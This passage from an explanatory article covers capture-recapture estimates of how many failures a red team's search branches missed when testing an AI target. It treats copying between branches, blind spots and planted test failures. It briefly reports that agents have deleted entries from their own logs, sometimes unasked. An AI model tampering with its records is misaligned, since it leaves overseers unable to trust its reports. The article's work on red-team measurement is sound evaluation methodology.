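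A sealed branch that runs on the same model still tends to find the same easy failures, so the estimate will often be too low. A different model or a human tester should help, as the third source did in Theodoro's experiment. The choice of comparison can change the estimate considerably, as in the study of 40 human testers by Yu and colleagues. Testers with a language model made 104 distinct findings and testers without one made 62, with 46 in common. This gives an estimated total of 140, so the 120 that people found would be about 86% of it. But people had made only 14 of the 22 findings that the model made by itself. If those 22 were all distinct, people had found 64% of them, and applying that share to the 120 raises the estimated total to 189. Twenty-two findings are too few for a precise figure, but the first estimate was probably too low.

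Another safeguard is to let every branch work alone at first and count the overlap before sharing begins. This needs no permanently sealed branches, but it delays any benefit from sharing and may produce too few findings to be useful. If each of two branches finds ten of the 200 failures, their expected overlap is 0.5. Early findings also tend to be the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. Once sharing starts, the red team can't get another independent count by separating the same branches, because they have already read the findings, so it would have to start new branches with no memory of the run.

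A red team can help itself identify possible copies by recording who found each failure first and what each branch had read by then. Suppose the two branches that copied have 40 failures in common, and the records show that the second branch had read about 34 of them before reproducing them. Without those 34, the second branch has 26 findings, six of which are among the first branch's 60, and the estimate is 60 × 26 / 6 = 260. The second branch might have found some of the 34 on its own, so leaving out all of them probably makes the estimate too high. Leaving them in gives an estimate of 90. The true total of 200 lies between the two estimates, but the range is wide, and both could be too low if some failures are harder to find than others.

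Collecting these records takes storage and some care. Theodoro notes that agents have deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being asked. Having the forum software record what each branch opens is therefore safer than relying on the branches' own accounts. Even a complete record can miss influence that passes through a shared target.

A red team without any of these safeguards could report a range that allows for some dependence. Capture–recapture estimates the number of unseen failures as

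(found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both,

and Theodoro tested intervals that allow for multiplying this number by a factor of up to 2. In about half of the runs in that experiment, the factor needed to reach the true total was between 0.83 and 1.29. In the copying example, the formula gives 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 unseen failures, but there are really 120, so the factor would have to be 12. Nothing in the counts would tell the red team to choose such a large number.

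### Failures that no branch could find

All of these estimates cover only failures that the search could produce. Suppose the target has another 50 failures that appear only in conversations lasting several hours, and every branch stops after ten minutes. The two independent branches would still find 60 failures each, with 18 in common, so the estimate would still be 200. Adding more branches of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 250.

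Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar. Sampling elsewhere would never reveal the species that live only there. In fuzzing, a whole section of a program may run only if the input contains a particular code, and a fuzzer that never generates that code produces no evidence of what it is missing.

Language models can have similar blind spots. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by the security company Snyk, compared Claude Opus 4.6's code reviews with findings from the company's scanner. The model reported everything the scanner had found in ten classes of vulnerability, including SQL injection, and nothing the scanner had found in four others, including cross-site request forgery. Some of the scanner's findings may be false alarms. But if the four classes do contain real vulnerabilities, two reviews by this model would both miss them while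 agreeing on the other ten classes, and a capture–recapture estimate of the number missed would be too low.

The same limit applies to searches for prompts. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used a version of Chao1 to estimate how many useful pieces of a prompt their search had missed. The pieces came from web searches, a language model's suggestions and another prompt optimiser's output. Spangher and colleagues note that the estimate covers only what "this sampling process has not yet drawn".

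A red team can look for blind spots by planting known failures in the target. If it plants ten failures that need long conversations and its branches find none of them, the branches probably miss natural failures of that kind too. Finding all ten would be weaker evidence that the branches have no blind spot, because planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, and people can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.
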